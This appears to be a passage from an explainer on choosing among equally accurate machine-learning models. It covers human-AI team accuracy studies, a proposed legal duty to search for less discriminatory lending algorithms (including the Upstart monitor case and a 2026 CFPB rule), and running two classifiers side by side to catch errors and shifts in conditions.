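Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, include this reaction in their model of how people use advice. A person who feels confident follows her own judgment. Otherwise, she accepts the advice with a probability r, which equals the share of cases on which the AI agrees with her when she is confident. In the example, if the errors are unrelated, she agrees with Model A on 77% of the easy lesions and with Model B on 90.5%. Team accuracy with A is

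0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × (0.77 × 95 + 0.23 × 70) = 92.1%,

compared with 87.0% with B. Model A loses some of its advantage but is still the better adviser. It would become the worse one only if she followed it on fewer than about 36% of the hard lesions.

#### Training models for the team

Bansal and colleagues tried to build better advisers by training models to maximise the team's score. In their main experiment, a correct decision earned one point and a wrong one lost a point. A simulated person was always right when she solved a case herself, but she lost half a point for doing so. Solving a case therefore earned her 0.5 points overall, so she should accept the model's advice only if it was at least 75% confident. She ignored advice below that level, so making it more accurate didn't help unless the model also became confident enough for her to accept it.

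The researchers compared these models with ordinary ones on two artificial datasets and four real ones, using two types of model on each. Expected earnings, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to the correct answers, rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but the points the team actually earned fell in 9, including all 8 on real data.

The results on credit risk and rearrest suggest one reason. With the new models, expected and actual earnings were both 0.50 points per case, exactly what a person earns by solving everything herself. The training seems to have produced models with such low confidence that she never accepted their advice. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the data found models that raised earnings above those from the ordinary models on two of the real datasets, but by less than 0.01 points per case.

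Amin and colleagues tested their approach on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. They trained one model to help people where they are unsure and another to agree with people where they are confident. They also paired the two models, showing the advice of whichever was more confident about each picture. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

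| Model | Accuracy alone | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to help where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained to agree with confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Pair of the last two | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model trained to help unsure people was about 9 points less accurate than the ordinary one, yet its team did slightly better. This fits the claim that the most accurate model needn't be the best adviser. The pair's result is harder to interpret because, although its team did best, the pair was also far more accurate than any other model and would have done even better without the person. The researchers had stopped training each model early, at about human accuracy, to leave people something to contribute.

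Both studies used simulated people. Amin and colleagues based their simulation on judgments from a pilot study of 500 images, but nobody worked with the new models. A hospital choosing between two finished products would learn more from a trial than from either study. It could have its doctors diagnose the test photographs unaided, see which classifier is right where the doctors are wrong, and then randomly assign doctors to work with one classifier or the other.

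Such a trial measures what the hospital cares about most, but it takes up doctors' time and may need repeating as they gain experience. It also misses any flaw that the photographs don't expose, so the ruler model could win if the trial used the test set with the rulers.

### Choosing by who is affected

If one of two equally accurate credit models approves far fewer women than the other, a lender can choose the model with the smaller gap between men's and women's approval rates. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that US law should require companies to look for less discriminatory models in lending, housing and employment.

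Their proposal builds on the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group. A plaintiff first has to show the disadvantage. The company can then defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the same need with less disparate impact. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that having many equally accurate models matters for this last step, because some will have less disparate impact than others.

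Black and colleagues would require the company to show that it had made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before using its own. A rejected applicant usually lacks the data and means to train rival models, whereas developers try many versions anyway and could compare approval rates across groups along with accuracy. Some changes take little effort. For example, researchers working with US tax data reduced disparities by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud.

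To run the search, the company has to collect or infer applicants' race or sex. It also needs fresh test data, because the model that looks fairest among hundreds of candidates may owe part of its lead to chance. More accurate models also leave less room to narrow the gap in approval rates. Two models that each have a 5% error rate can differ on at most 10% of applicants, so a large gap may remain after any search.

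#### When is a model accurate enough?

Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. The monitor then tried every possible subset of the model's input features, adjusted the training settings, and found several alternative models with smaller disparities.

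The monitor counted an alternative model as equivalent to Upstart's if its accuracy fell within the statistical uncertainty in the performance of Upstart's model. Upstart objected that this approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. The two sides never agreed on how to decide whether models perform comparably.

If the company can't tell from its data which model is better, it has little reason to call the fairer one worse. But the range of uncertainty is wider with less data, so a clearly worse model could count as equivalent in a small test. A company could address this by deciding in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose, then using a test large enough to detect a loss of that size.

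Black and colleagues cite the case as evidence that a search can succeed even if it covers only part of the development process. It also took almost two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

The legal basis for the proposal has since weakened in lending. In April 2026, the US consumer finance regulator finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. Fair housing and other groups had already sued in May, and written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment*). A second lawsuit followed in October (The Legal 500, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation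 B Amendments*, 2026). Employment and housing come under separate laws, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991.

A lender can still voluntarily compare the models' approval rates without needing an explanation of either one. But the comparison doesn't show whether the fairer model relies on a spurious feature. Black and colleagues also warn that finding a less discriminatory version doesn't justify using a fundamentally flawed algorithm.

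### Keeping both models

A hospital that can't choose between two equally accurate classifiers could run both, accept their answer when they agree, and have a doctor decide when they don't. The benefit depends on how many errors the classifiers share. The next table assumes 1,000 photographs, two classifiers that are each right on 900, and a doctor who is right on 80% of the cases she decides.

| Errors that both models make | Photographs sent to the doctor | Accuracy when the models agree | Final accuracy |
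|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| 50 | 100 | 94.4% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

If the models share 10 errors, both are right on 810 photographs and they disagree on 180. The doctor gets 144 of those 180 right, for a total of 954. Tied models are each right on half of their disagreements, so the doctor improves on a single model if she is right on more than half of them. But she may well get fewer than the assumed 80% right, because these photographs are probably harder than average.

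If the hospital can't spare a doctor, it could use an ensemble, which combines several models' answers, for example by majority vote. If three models were each right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, their majority vote would be right 97.2% of the time. But models trained on similar data share many errors, so the gain would be smaller. An ensemble is also harder to explain than one model, because models that give the same answer may reach it in different ways.

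Running two models also gives the hospital a warning that conditions have changed. In the ruler example, the lesion model and the ruler model would disagree on 18% of the original photographs but on about 31% of those from the clinic without rulers, again assuming that their errors are unrelated within each group. The hospital could notice this rise before it had any biopsy results.

Two models that had both learned to rely on rulers would give no such warning. In the clinic without rulers, they would often both classify a melanoma as harmless, and the doctor would never see those cases.
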